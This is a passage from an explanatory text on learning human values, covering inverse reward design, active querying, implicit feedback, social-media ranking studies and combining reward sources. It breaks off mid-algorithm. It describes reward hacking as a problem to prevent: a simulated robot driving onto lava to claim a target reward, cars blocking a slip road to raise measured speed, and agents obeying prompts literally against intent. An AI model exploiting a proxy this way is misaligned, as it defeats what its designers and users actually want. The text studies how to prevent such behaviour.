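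As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its feature counts, such as the number of squares of grass it crosses. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, and let φ be the average feature counts of an AI that optimises the proxy in the training environment. The expected true reward is then w·φ, which means each weight times its count, added up. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

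where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ′) over every proxy the designer could have written, with φ′ standing for the feature counts that each of those proxies would produce.

The AI can't leave out Z(w), because it is different for each candidate. Without it, the AI would favour reward functions that give every path a high value. Adding 5 to the value of every path doesn't change which path is best, but it multiplies exp(β × w·φ) by e⁵ᵝ. It also multiplies Z(w) by e⁵ᵝ, so dividing by Z(w) cancels the change.

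### A small map worked by hand

Suppose Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. Her training map has two routes, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. She gives each square of dirt −1 and each square of grass −3. She doesn't think of lava, so its weight is 0. The dirt route totals −4 and the grass route −6, so the robot takes the dirt route.

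The AI considers six reconstructions. Dirt is worth −1 in all of them, grass is worth −1 or −3, and lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. Suppose that the AI gives them equal prior probability, that Alice could have written any of the six as her proxy, and that β is 1. The robot crosses the dirt under the three proxies with grass at −3, and crosses the grass under the other three.

If Alice truly values grass at −3, the probability that she would write the proxy she did is

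e⁻⁴ ÷ (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁶) = 0.294

If she truly values it at −1, the grass route is worth −2, and the probability is

e⁻⁴ ÷ (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻²) = 0.040

The value of lava doesn't appear in either calculation. After seeing the proxy, the AI is 88% sure that grass is worth −3, but it still gives each of the three values for lava a probability of one third, as before.

The AI would reach the same conclusion if Alice had written −10 for lava. This observation model treats all proxies that lead to the same behaviour on the training map as equivalent, so the AI ignores an explicit warning about something the map doesn't contain. That seems wrong, since someone who penalises lava usually wants it avoided. The AI could take the warning into account if its designers assumed that Alice had an environment with lava in mind.

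Now the robot gets a new map, where it can reach the target over one square of lava or four squares of dirt. A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava, because that route scores 0 and the dirt route scores −4. A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior does the same, since the average value of lava is also 0. Averaging would keep the robot off the lava only if the prior already made lava more likely to be bad than good. The robot needs a different rule for choosing a route if it is to benefit from knowing that lava's reward is uncertain.

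### Approximating the normalising term

The sum in Z(w) was easy to compute with six proxies. On a realistic problem, the designer could have written infinitely many, and the AI would have to solve a planning problem to find out what each one leads to. It would also have to repeat the sum for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

The first method draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each, and sums over the sample. *Inverse Reward Design* reports that adding the candidate w itself to the sample helped.

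The second replaces the sum over proxies with one over the paths the robot could take:

Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(w·φ(path)) over all paths)ᵝ

The posterior is then the one that maximum-entropy IRL would give after β demonstrations, each with the feature counts φ. The AI works out what the proxy would make it do on the training map, then runs IRL as if it had seen a person do this β times. The better it estimates the designer to be at writing reward functions, the more demonstrations it assumes.

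In Alice's case, someone who follows the maximum-entropy path formula takes the dirt route with probability 0.881 if grass is worth −3 and 0.119 if it is worth −1. One pretended demonstration therefore makes the AI 88% sure of −3, and three make it 99.8% sure. The result for one demonstration exactly matches the full calculation because the map is so simple, but in general the two methods' answers differ somewhat. Pretended demonstrations on a map without lava give no information about lava, however many are used.

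IRD is close to ordinary IRL because the designer's function is useful only as a description of good behaviour in the training environment. IRD therefore has many of the same ambiguities as inference from behaviour. Its advantage is that the AI doesn't treat a reward function that worked in one environment as a complete statement of what the designer wants.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the uncertainty to make the robot cautious. The robot samples several sets of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. On Alice's new map, the worst case for lava is −10 and the dirt route is worth −4, so the robot takes the dirt route.

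The robot can apply the rule by finding the worst sample for the whole path, or by finding the worst sample for each step separately and adding up the results. Suppose it has two samples, one in which lava is worth −10 and ice is worth 10, and another in which the values are reversed. A path over one square of each is worth 0 in both samples, so its worst case as a whole is 0. Step by step, the worst case is −10 for each square, or −20 in total, even though neither sample gives both a negative value.

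The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic, but it worked much better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a small sample represents the posterior poorly. Suppose there are four unfamiliar kinds of terrain, each with an independent one in three chance of being bad in any given sample. With ten samples, there is only a 12% chance that some sample has all four bad at once, but a 93% chance that each kind is bad in at least one sample, which is enough for the step-by-step rule to recognise every danger.

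Unlike averaging, worst-case planning can also make choices that depend on the zero point of each reconstruction, which is arbitrary. This happens because it compares numbers from different reconstructions. The table shows two options, first with their original rewards and then with the reward of Y subtracted from both.

| | Reconstruction 1 | Reconstruction 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8 | 5 |
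| Y | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| X, relative to Y | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Y, relative to Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making Y the zero point doesn't change the difference between X and Y under any reconstruction, but it changes the worst-case rule's choice from X to Y. With Y at zero, the robot chooses X only if X is at least as good as Y under every sampled reconstruction.

The robot therefore needs a reference point, something whose value is the same in every reconstruction. In Alice's example, fixing dirt at −1 played this role. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three general choices:

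- *The starting state.* The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure what to do.
- *The average features of its behaviour in training.* When unsure, the robot tries to do something similar to what the proxy made it do on the training map.
- *All the paths it could take.* The robot subtracts the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normalising term, so it looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

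The second choice performed best. They suggest this was because the test maps were similar to the training map, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it took in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. None of these defaults is safe everywhere. A surgical robot, for example, could do a lot of harm if it stopped moving whenever it was unsure.

### The Lavaland experiments

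Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot's path touched lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot had features that directly indicated the type of terrain. One version tested side effects by giving the robot a lava indicator that was never active in training. The other tested *reward hacking*, where an AI gets a high proxy reward in a way the designer didn't want. Here the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a literal robot could drive onto lava to collect the reward for reaching the target. The IRD robot inferred that the proxy gave no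 reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to the target on which both agreed.

The other two versions were harder. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no indicator for the terrain itself. The simulated designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

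In the paper's bar chart of results, the IRD robot touched lava substantially less often than the literal robot. It avoided lava reliably with indicators, and the pattern was much the same with the 50 raw numbers. All methods did considerably worse with the classifier, because it had to label every square of lava as dirt, grass or target. If it labelled even one square as a target, the literal robot had a strong reason to go there. The IRD robot had to infer both a linear reward and its uncertainty about that reward from features the classifier had already distorted.

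The result with raw numbers is the most encouraging of the four, since nobody had told the robot that lava was a separate category. However, the experiment compared the IRD robot only with a literal one, not with one that averaged over the IRD posterior, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the worst-case rule. In Alice's example, all of it came from the worst-case rule. The experiment also had no human designers. In the indicator versions, the researchers drew the proxy rewards at random.

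### What IRD depends on

The worst-case rule that keeps the robot off lava also keeps it away from anything else it hasn't seen. If the unfamiliar square on Alice's map were a pot of gold worth 10, the robot would still plan as if it were worth −10 and walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be the main way to fix this.

IRD also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. If the robot in Lavaland described each square by how red, green and blue it was, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would match what the designer wanted. A penalty on red that kept the robot off lava would also keep it off a brick path. Linear rewards are still common, though. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 paper, explains that they make the inference tractable and the rewards easier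 to interpret.

The observation model also assumes that designers' errors are random, but real designers may repeat the same mistake. And it assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this second assumption fails in the benchmarks they use. In one, the proxy reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic on a motorway. The cars maximise it by blocking the slip road so that nobody else can join. An AI applying IRD with this motorway as its training environment would treat the blocked slip road as evidence of what the designer wanted.

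Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Expectation Alignment*. A designer may be wrong about how the world works, and they prove that in some such cases no single reward function produces the wanted behaviour in both the world the designer imagines and the real one. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has them the wrong way round. Any reward that makes the robot press the right switch in the imagined world makes it press the wrong one in reality. They conclude that methods like IRD, which look for one true reward function, can't solve the general problem.

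The example seems to depend on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would work in both worlds, and IRD defines reward functions over states. Other examples might support the theorem, but this one is weak evidence against IRD. It is more useful as a warning about the training environment. If the AI runs the inference on the real switches when the designer imagined them reversed, it will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible proxy.

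Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method asks the designer questions. It assumes the AI knows the designer's picture of the world, and works out which states every optimal policy visits in that picture and which states none of them visits. The first group may contain goals and the second may contain things to avoid. If the AI can't satisfy all of these possible requirements in the real world, it asks about the ones that conflict. In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A baseline based on IRD violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average, but it gave fixed rewards to the two groups of states instead of computing a posterior, so the comparison is weak evidence about IRD itself.

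### Asking the designer

Designers can give the AI more information by writing several reward functions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they write a separate one for each environment, and it only has to work there. The AI treats all of them as observations of the same true reward, so it can multiply their likelihoods just as it multiplied those of Alice's evenings. If Alice wrote a second reward function for a map with lava, it would provide the information that the first one couldn't. This approach made the task easier for designers and led to better results overall. A later method, Multitask IRD, handles reward functions that conflict.

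The AI can also choose what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalising only the price, and the AI picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the AI picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. Later the AI buys her a cheap overnight flight, because she never noticed that she had left out a penalty for flying overnight.

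Ordinary IRD can't recover her dislike of overnight flights. Her final proxy shows only that the nonstop flight was the best one available in training, which is true whether or not she minds flying at night. So the AI offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would choose a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wanted, but her choice of the $8 one shows she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

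Asking a designer to compare suboptimal behaviours can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. A perfectly rational designer choosing a favourite from five possible proxies can give only five different answers, while a series of pairwise choices can reveal any of the 120 possible rankings. Questions with few options also solve the problem with the normalising term, Z(w). If Alice chooses among five reward functions, Z(w) is a sum of five terms, and the AI can plan for all five reward functions in advance.

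To pick a question, Mindermann and colleagues maximise the *expected information gain*:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the AI knew the true reward)

The first term favours questions whose answers the AI can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would find it hard to choose. They also tried *feature queries*, in which Alice sets one or a few of the weights while the AI fixes the others at informative values. She could set them with sliders and watch how the behaviour changes.

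They tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid world with 20 objects that were good or bad to be near. After as few as five answers, small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than repeated IRD did, and questions chosen for their information gain did better still. The method could also learn a nonlinear reward function from questions about linear ones. But when the AI wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became quite certain and still made serious mistakes. All the answers came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula that the AI assumed, with the same β.

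Active IRD lets the AI ask about overnight flights, because they existed in Alice's training environment, but questions about behaviour on a map without lava can't reveal how much she dislikes lava. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore has the AI keep asking questions after it starts work. The AI collects the environments it meets into batches, asks about the behaviour of a few reward functions in each of them, and carries its posterior over to the next batch. It plans cautiously until it is more certain.

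In Liampas's 12-by-12 grid world, active IRD with a single training environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers, but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when each new batch introduced features the AI had never seen. Using several environments seems to account for much of the gain, because a wrong reward function that produces good behavior on one map may produce bad behavior on another. These answers were simulated too, and each question needs a separate answer for every environment in the batch. Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch, but the AI then never settled on a reward function.

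Liampas also compared the worst-case rule with one that takes the average reward and subtracts a multiple of its variance. A multiple of one gave the best balance between reward and certainty. But this penalty can make an AI reject obviously good options. Suppose something is worth either 100 or 130, with equal probability. Its average is 115 and its variance is 225, so its score is −110, and the AI would choose a guaranteed 0 instead. The worst-case rule would value it at 100 and accept it, if 0 is a suitable reference point. Liampas calls the general problem *blindness to success*. While the AI was still very uncertain, the cautious versions of it often stayed near the starting square and gave up most of the available reward.

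### Newer work on written rewards

Some recent methods also treat a written reward as only partly reliable, but do so while the AI is still training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that makes smaller updates when the written reward is likely to be far from the true reward. The AI then learns less from a surprisingly high score that may come from a mistake in the reward function.

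Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead repair the proxy by adding a correction, which they learn by showing people two stretches of behaviour and asking which is better. One comes from an AI optimising the current reward, and the other from a reference policy that may be quite poor. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high.

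They tested this on four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and watering tomatoes in a grid world. With simulated answers, it matched or beat every method they compared it with, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer answers. This is useful where IRD's assumption about the training environment fails. But the result is again a single reward function, with no record of where it might be wrong. In the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for long enough made the patient's results worse.

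Language models now also write reward functions. According to a 2025 survey, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a typical system has the model write several candidates as code, trains a policy on each, and refines the one that performs best. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises this search as a tree of reward functions and the strategies behind them. *RDA* (2026) extends Singh's reward design problem to start from an instruction, such as text or video, and looks for the reward function whose trained policy best follows that instruction.

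These systems automate the designer's job of writing a reward function, but an AI still needs to infer what the designer meant. If a simulator contains no lava, a reward function's success there is no evidence that it handles lava correctly, however many candidates it beat. The survey also describes Text2Reward, in which people without technical training watch the trained policy and say what is wrong with it. Once they have no more complaints, they have approved only the behaviour they saw. An AI could apply IRD to the resulting reward function, using the simulator as the training environment. The language model might also help with the prior, since its training data includes a lot of text about lava.

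Most people who use AI agents write prompts rather than reward functions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as the proxy reward and the user's intention as the true one. The prompt leaves out some requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still miss a requirement, break a constraint or choose a rejected alternative. To apply IRD here, the agent would need to know which situations the user had in mind when writing the prompt, which is much harder to find out than which map a robot trained on.

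## Evidence other than actions, and what to do when it conflicts

A prompt or a written reward function is evidence of a person's values, as their behaviour is. Alice may also say what she would like, choose between two options the AI shows her, push a robot's arm aside, or leave her house in a state that suits her. These sources can fill some of the gaps that her actions leave. But each needs its own observation model, and if one of those models is wrong, two sources can strongly support opposite conclusions about her values.

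### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the Boltzmann formula can cover most of these sources. Their idea is to treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. The options may be words or button presses, which have no reward of their own, so the AI also needs a *grounding*, a rule that translates each option into behaviour that does have a reward. Then

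P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour the option stands for)

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | Itself |
| Correction | All the ways Alice could have pushed the robot | The robot's path, bent to include the push |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or finishing the plan |
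| Instruction | The instructions she might have given | Every behaviour that fits it, all equally likely |
| Written reward | The reward functions she might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |
| State of a room | The states the room could be in | The pasts that lead to it |

For the off switch, the formula becomes

P(off) = exp(β × r(stop)) ÷ [exp(β × r(stop)) + exp(β × r(carry on))]

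where r is the reward of each course. Suppose a robot is carrying the box of letters from Alice's attic to the bin. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 1 if she doesn't care about the letters and −3 if she does. With β = 2, she switches the robot off with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.998 in the second, so switching it off multiplies the odds that she cares by about 8. A robot that treated the switch only as a command would stop but learn nothing, and might pick up the box again the next day.

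An instruction usually fits many behaviours, so its likelihood depends on their average reward:

P(instruction) = exp(β × average reward of the behaviours that fit it) ÷ (the same expression summed over every instruction she might have given)

Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Suppose Alice could have said either "don't go into the water" or "stay where you are", and that the robot can stand still or walk round the pond. If she wants something from the other side, walking round is worth 1 and standing still 0. If she wants the robot to stay, the values are reversed. Both behaviours obey "don't go into the water", so that instruction has an average reward of 0.5 in either case, while "stay where you are" is worth 0 in the first case and 1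 in the second. With β = 2, she gives the instruction about water 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A robot given that instruction can therefore conclude that she probably wants it to walk round.

This inference depends on what else Alice might have said, which the AI usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set of options can make the inferred reward worse. They also suggest learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If Alice switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, something may be badly wrong with its plan. But the AI would be wrong to conclude this if the off switch is the only control she knows about.

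### Alice says she wants toast

Statements can cover things a person has never been able to bring about. Alice could tell the AI to keep her father's letters before anyone threatened to throw them out. She can also give reasons, which might show whether she eats cake because she likes it best or because she gives in to temptation.

Those two explanations are hypotheses A and C, which fit her evenings equally well. Now Alice says that she wants toast. The AI can treat this as a choice between saying "toast" and saying "cake". If temptation doesn't affect her while she is talking and β is 2, she says "toast" with probability 0.12 under A and 0.88 under C. If the AI initially considered A and C equally probable, it now gives C a probability of 0.88.

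But she may have other reasons for saying it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) discuss almost the same case in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, where Alice asks for avocado toast but almost always eats cake. They point out that she may only want to impress her friends. Suppose this adds 2 to the appeal of saying "toast". She then says it with probability 0.88 under A and 0.998 under C, and the AI's probability for C rises only from 50% to 53%. If the AI thinks honesty and showing off are equally likely, its probability for C rises to 65%.

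More evidence of the same kinds may not settle the question. Compare two accounts of Alice:

- She prefers cake, and says "toast" to impress people.
- She prefers toast, says so honestly, and eats cake because of temptation.

Both predict that she will eat cake on 88% of evenings and say "toast" 88% of the time, so observing more evenings and conversations would not change their odds. The AI could ask her when her friends are away, but this helps only if it assumes she is honest in private, which is another normative assumption, like the earlier one that people choose better when calm.

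### Comparisons, corrections and praise

With comparisons, the AI can choose the question. It can ask Alice about two futures that she could never have produced herself, and about differences that her daily life never tests. This is one reason developers use comparisons heavily to train language models. However, an answer gives no information about anything the two options have in common. In a grid world example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths that both reach the goal. The answer shows that the person dislikes walking on the rug, but not that they want to reach the goal.

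Corrections can reveal preferences Alice would not have thought to mention until she saw the robot violate them. If she pushes the robot's arm away from her laptop while it is carrying coffee, the robot can infer that she doesn't want coffee above the laptop and plan differently next time. The usual grounding takes the point she moved and smoothly adjusts the rest of the path around it. But she may have pushed the arm only because she was reaching for a pen, in which case the robot learns a preference she doesn't have.

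Praise and blame can depend on what a person expected of a robot, and Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a robot this way. Someone whose robot usually drops five plates may praise it for dropping only one. A robot that treated this praise as a direct report of reward would learn that dropping one plate is good. In their formalism, praise means that the robot behaved better than the person expected, so the robot also needs to estimate that expectation.

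### What an undisturbed room shows

People often forget to mention preferences that the world already satisfies. For example, they may not think to tell a robot to avoid knocking over vases. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes learning such preferences from the state of the environment when the robot starts operating. People have already been acting in that environment, so its state partly reflects what they want.

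Suppose there is a vase in the middle of Alice's living room. If she didn't care about it, she would have a one in three chance of walking into it and breaking it each time she crossed the room. If she did care, she would always walk around it. After ten crossings, the chance that the vase is still intact is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, if she doesn't care and 100% if she does. A robot that finds the vase intact can therefore multiply its odds that she cares by about 58, even though it never saw her cross the room.

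In general, the robot has to consider every past that could have led to the present:

P(state | reward function) = sum of P(past | reward function) over all pasts that end in that state

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts with a guess at the reward function and computes how likely each possible past would be under it. It then adjusts the reward as maximum causal entropy IRL would if those pasts had been observed, giving more weight to the likelier ones. It repeats these steps until it can't make the observed state any more probable, then returns a single reward function. They also derived a version that samples from the posterior, but it was slower and noisier.

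In the main experiment, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot that follows only her instruction breaks the vase. The algorithm uses the state of the room, with the vase intact, and Alice's starting position to infer a penalty for broken vases. It also infers a small reward for standing on carpet, because most routes to the door Alice had used cross carpet. When the robot adds the inferred reward to the instruction, it reaches the purple door without breaking the vase.

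A robot penalized for any change also avoids the vase. But when Shah and colleagues added a toy train that runs by itself, that robot immediately stepped on the train to stop its position from changing. A robot using their method left the train alone, because the train's intact condition was evidence of what Alice wanted but its position was not.

The method fails if Alice never had a chance to cause the damage. When the vase was far from her route, the algorithm learned almost nothing about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't given her starting position, because the inference then included pasts in which she would have had to walk around the vase.

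Similarly, unless Alice has cleared out her attic before and chosen to keep the letters, finding them there is not good evidence that she values them.

The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it remains unsure what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but can underestimate her goals. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, while two after many hours suggest that she hardly cares. Shah and colleagues' method would also give an AI no reason to preserve features of the world that suit people but that people did nothing to bring about. Their example is the oxygen in the atmosphere.

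### Inferring values from other values

An AI may already know enough about Alice to predict how she would feel about something new. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had to deal with one, but anyone who knows they value their health can predict they wouldn't want it there. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people want one thing because they expect it to lead to another.

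De Font-Reaulx expresses this with a formula:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + sum of its expected effects on other things the person values

Each effect is the difference between what the person expects if the outcome happens and what they expect if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam thinks that having flu is 10 points worse than not having it, and that a vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. If she has no other feelings about the vaccine, being vaccinated is worth (0.20 − 0.08) × 10 = 1.2 points to her. The AI can also reason in the other direction and infer from her getting a vaccine that she probably wants to avoid flu.

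According to de Font-Reaulx, ordinary IRL might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself and miss her wish to avoid flu. This criticism is partly fair. An IRL model that includes the later illness can avoid this mistake, as it did with Alice's walk to the bakery, but potential shaping can reintroduce the mistake. An AI can use Miriam's dislike of needles to rule out some of the shaped reconstructions.

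Inferring some values from others seems most useful for unprecedented events, where there is no behaviour to learn from. It should be easy for an AI to work out that people don't want a new kind of catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy much else that they value. This kind of inference is less useful for sentimental attachments. If Alice wants her children to know about their grandfather, the AI can infer that she would keep his letters for them, but if she simply treasures the letters, there may be no other value from which to infer that she would keep them.

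This kind of inference can also spread mistakes. If the AI is wrong about one basic value, it will misjudge everything that depends on that value. Even a correct inference may not be a good guide to action, because the person's beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless.

### When behaviour and stated preferences diverge

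Social media provides field evidence of how much stated and revealed preferences can disagree. A *stated preference* is what someone says they want, and a *revealed preference* is inferred from what they do. Platforms often rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as replies, reposts and time spent reading, which in effect treats engagement as a revealed preference.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. One question was whether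 they wanted to see tweets like the one they were rating.

The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary:

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
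| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If time spent were a good measure of what users want, they should have clearly preferred the tweets the ranking selected. In the study, users preferred those tweets only slightly overall, and they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The gap between behaviour and stated preference was therefore largest for politics.

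Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it removed tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Following what people say they want could therefore reinforce their existing views. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, so a platform with many more might find civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

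Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values in September and October 2024, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts users followed reflected the users' values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. The study isn't an exact replication, since users did not rate each post, and it is observational.

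The researchers trace much of the conflict to replies. According to 404 Media, likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched users' values, while replies often went to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) summarises the finding more broadly, as people engaging more with content they disagree with.

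In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the platform had the wrong grounding. It treated a reply as a choice to see more posts of the same kind, but an angry reply may mean the user wants fewer. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of posts that provoke anger. He said X had since given much more weight to replies to friends, which had cut such posts by an order of magnitude.

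Other researchers have tried asking users directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people preferred a feed based on an interview with them 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. When the feed was based on a structured form instead, the difference was not statistically significant, so the method of asking seems to matter too.

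None of these studies can show whether users' clicks or their answers better reflect their values. The users may have been giving in to temptation when they clicked, or trying to look thoughtful when they answered, like Alice with her cake and toast.

### Why multiplying the evidence can fail

The standard way to combine sources is to multiply their likelihoods, as the AI did for Alice's separate evenings. Jeon and colleagues show that this works for any mixture of feedback if the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed and each observation model is correct.

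Suppose the AI's models leave out both temptation and showing off. Alice eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, and in ten conversations she asks for toast nine times. The AI considers A, B (toast is worth 1 more than cake) and a reconstruction in which she likes both equally. With β = 2, the likelihoods are:

| Reconstruction | Evenings | Conversations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cake is better | 0.038 | 4 in a billion | 1.6 in 10 billion |
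| B: toast is better | 4 in a billion | 0.038 | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| Both are equal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.5 in 10 million |

If the AI started by giving all three reconstructions the same probability, it is now 99.97% sure that Alice doesn't mind which food she gets. Neither source supports this, because someone who didn't mind would hardly ever choose one food so consistently and ask for the other so consistently. This reconstruction is the most probable only because each of the others makes one half of the evidence almost impossible. The tiny products in the last column suggest that all three are wrong, but the AI loses this information when it rescales them to add up to 1.

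If the AI considers only A and B, the result depends on which source has supplied more data, even though the amount of data has nothing to do with which model is wrong. After the same ten evenings and only five conversations, all in favour of toast, the odds are e¹⁶ ÷ e¹⁰, or about 400 to 1, for cake. After another ten such conversations, the odds would favour toast.

A better model of Alice would solve the problem, but the AI's designers may not know what their model leaves out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore suggest that when two sources conflict, the AI should become less certain. It should keep considering a wide range of reward functions, act cautiously, and find out more.

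### Four requirements for a combined posterior

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that a separate method has already turned each source into a reward function, and that both are weighted sums of features. They want the combined distribution to meet four requirements, or desiderata:

1. *It should allow for separate errors in each feature.* One source may be right about cake and the other about toast, so the distribution should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other.
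2. *It should include intermediate trade-offs.* Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. The choices are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. One source would pick the first flight and the other the last, but the AI should also consider reward functions that would pick the two in between, and ask her.
3. *It should be informative about good behaviour.* If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately. If both sources would have the robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't need to ask about soap.
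4. *It should balance the two behaviours.* Reward functions that lead to each source's preferred behaviour should be about equally common, even if one source uses larger numbers.

The first and third requirements conflict, because the more the AI trusts what the two sources agree on, the worse it will do if both are wrong.

Adding the two reward functions can fail the third requirement. Suppose one source rewards cake and the other toast, both nut-free, and neither source mentions nuts. A nut bar scores 0.8 under each source because it is sweet like the cake and crunchy like the toast, so its total is 1.6, compared with 1 for the cake or the toast. The AI buys the nut bar, although it would have bought something nut-free if it had followed either source alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

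### Multitask inverse reward design

Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of weights. Like single-source IRD, it trusts a reward function only as a guide to good behaviour in the environment it came from. To produce one sample from the combined distribution, it follows these steps:

1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths through the environment. For each path, the agent follows the first reward function with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b.
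3. Run maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set, as though one person with one reward function had produced it.
4. Keep the resulting reward function as a sample, and start again with a new b.

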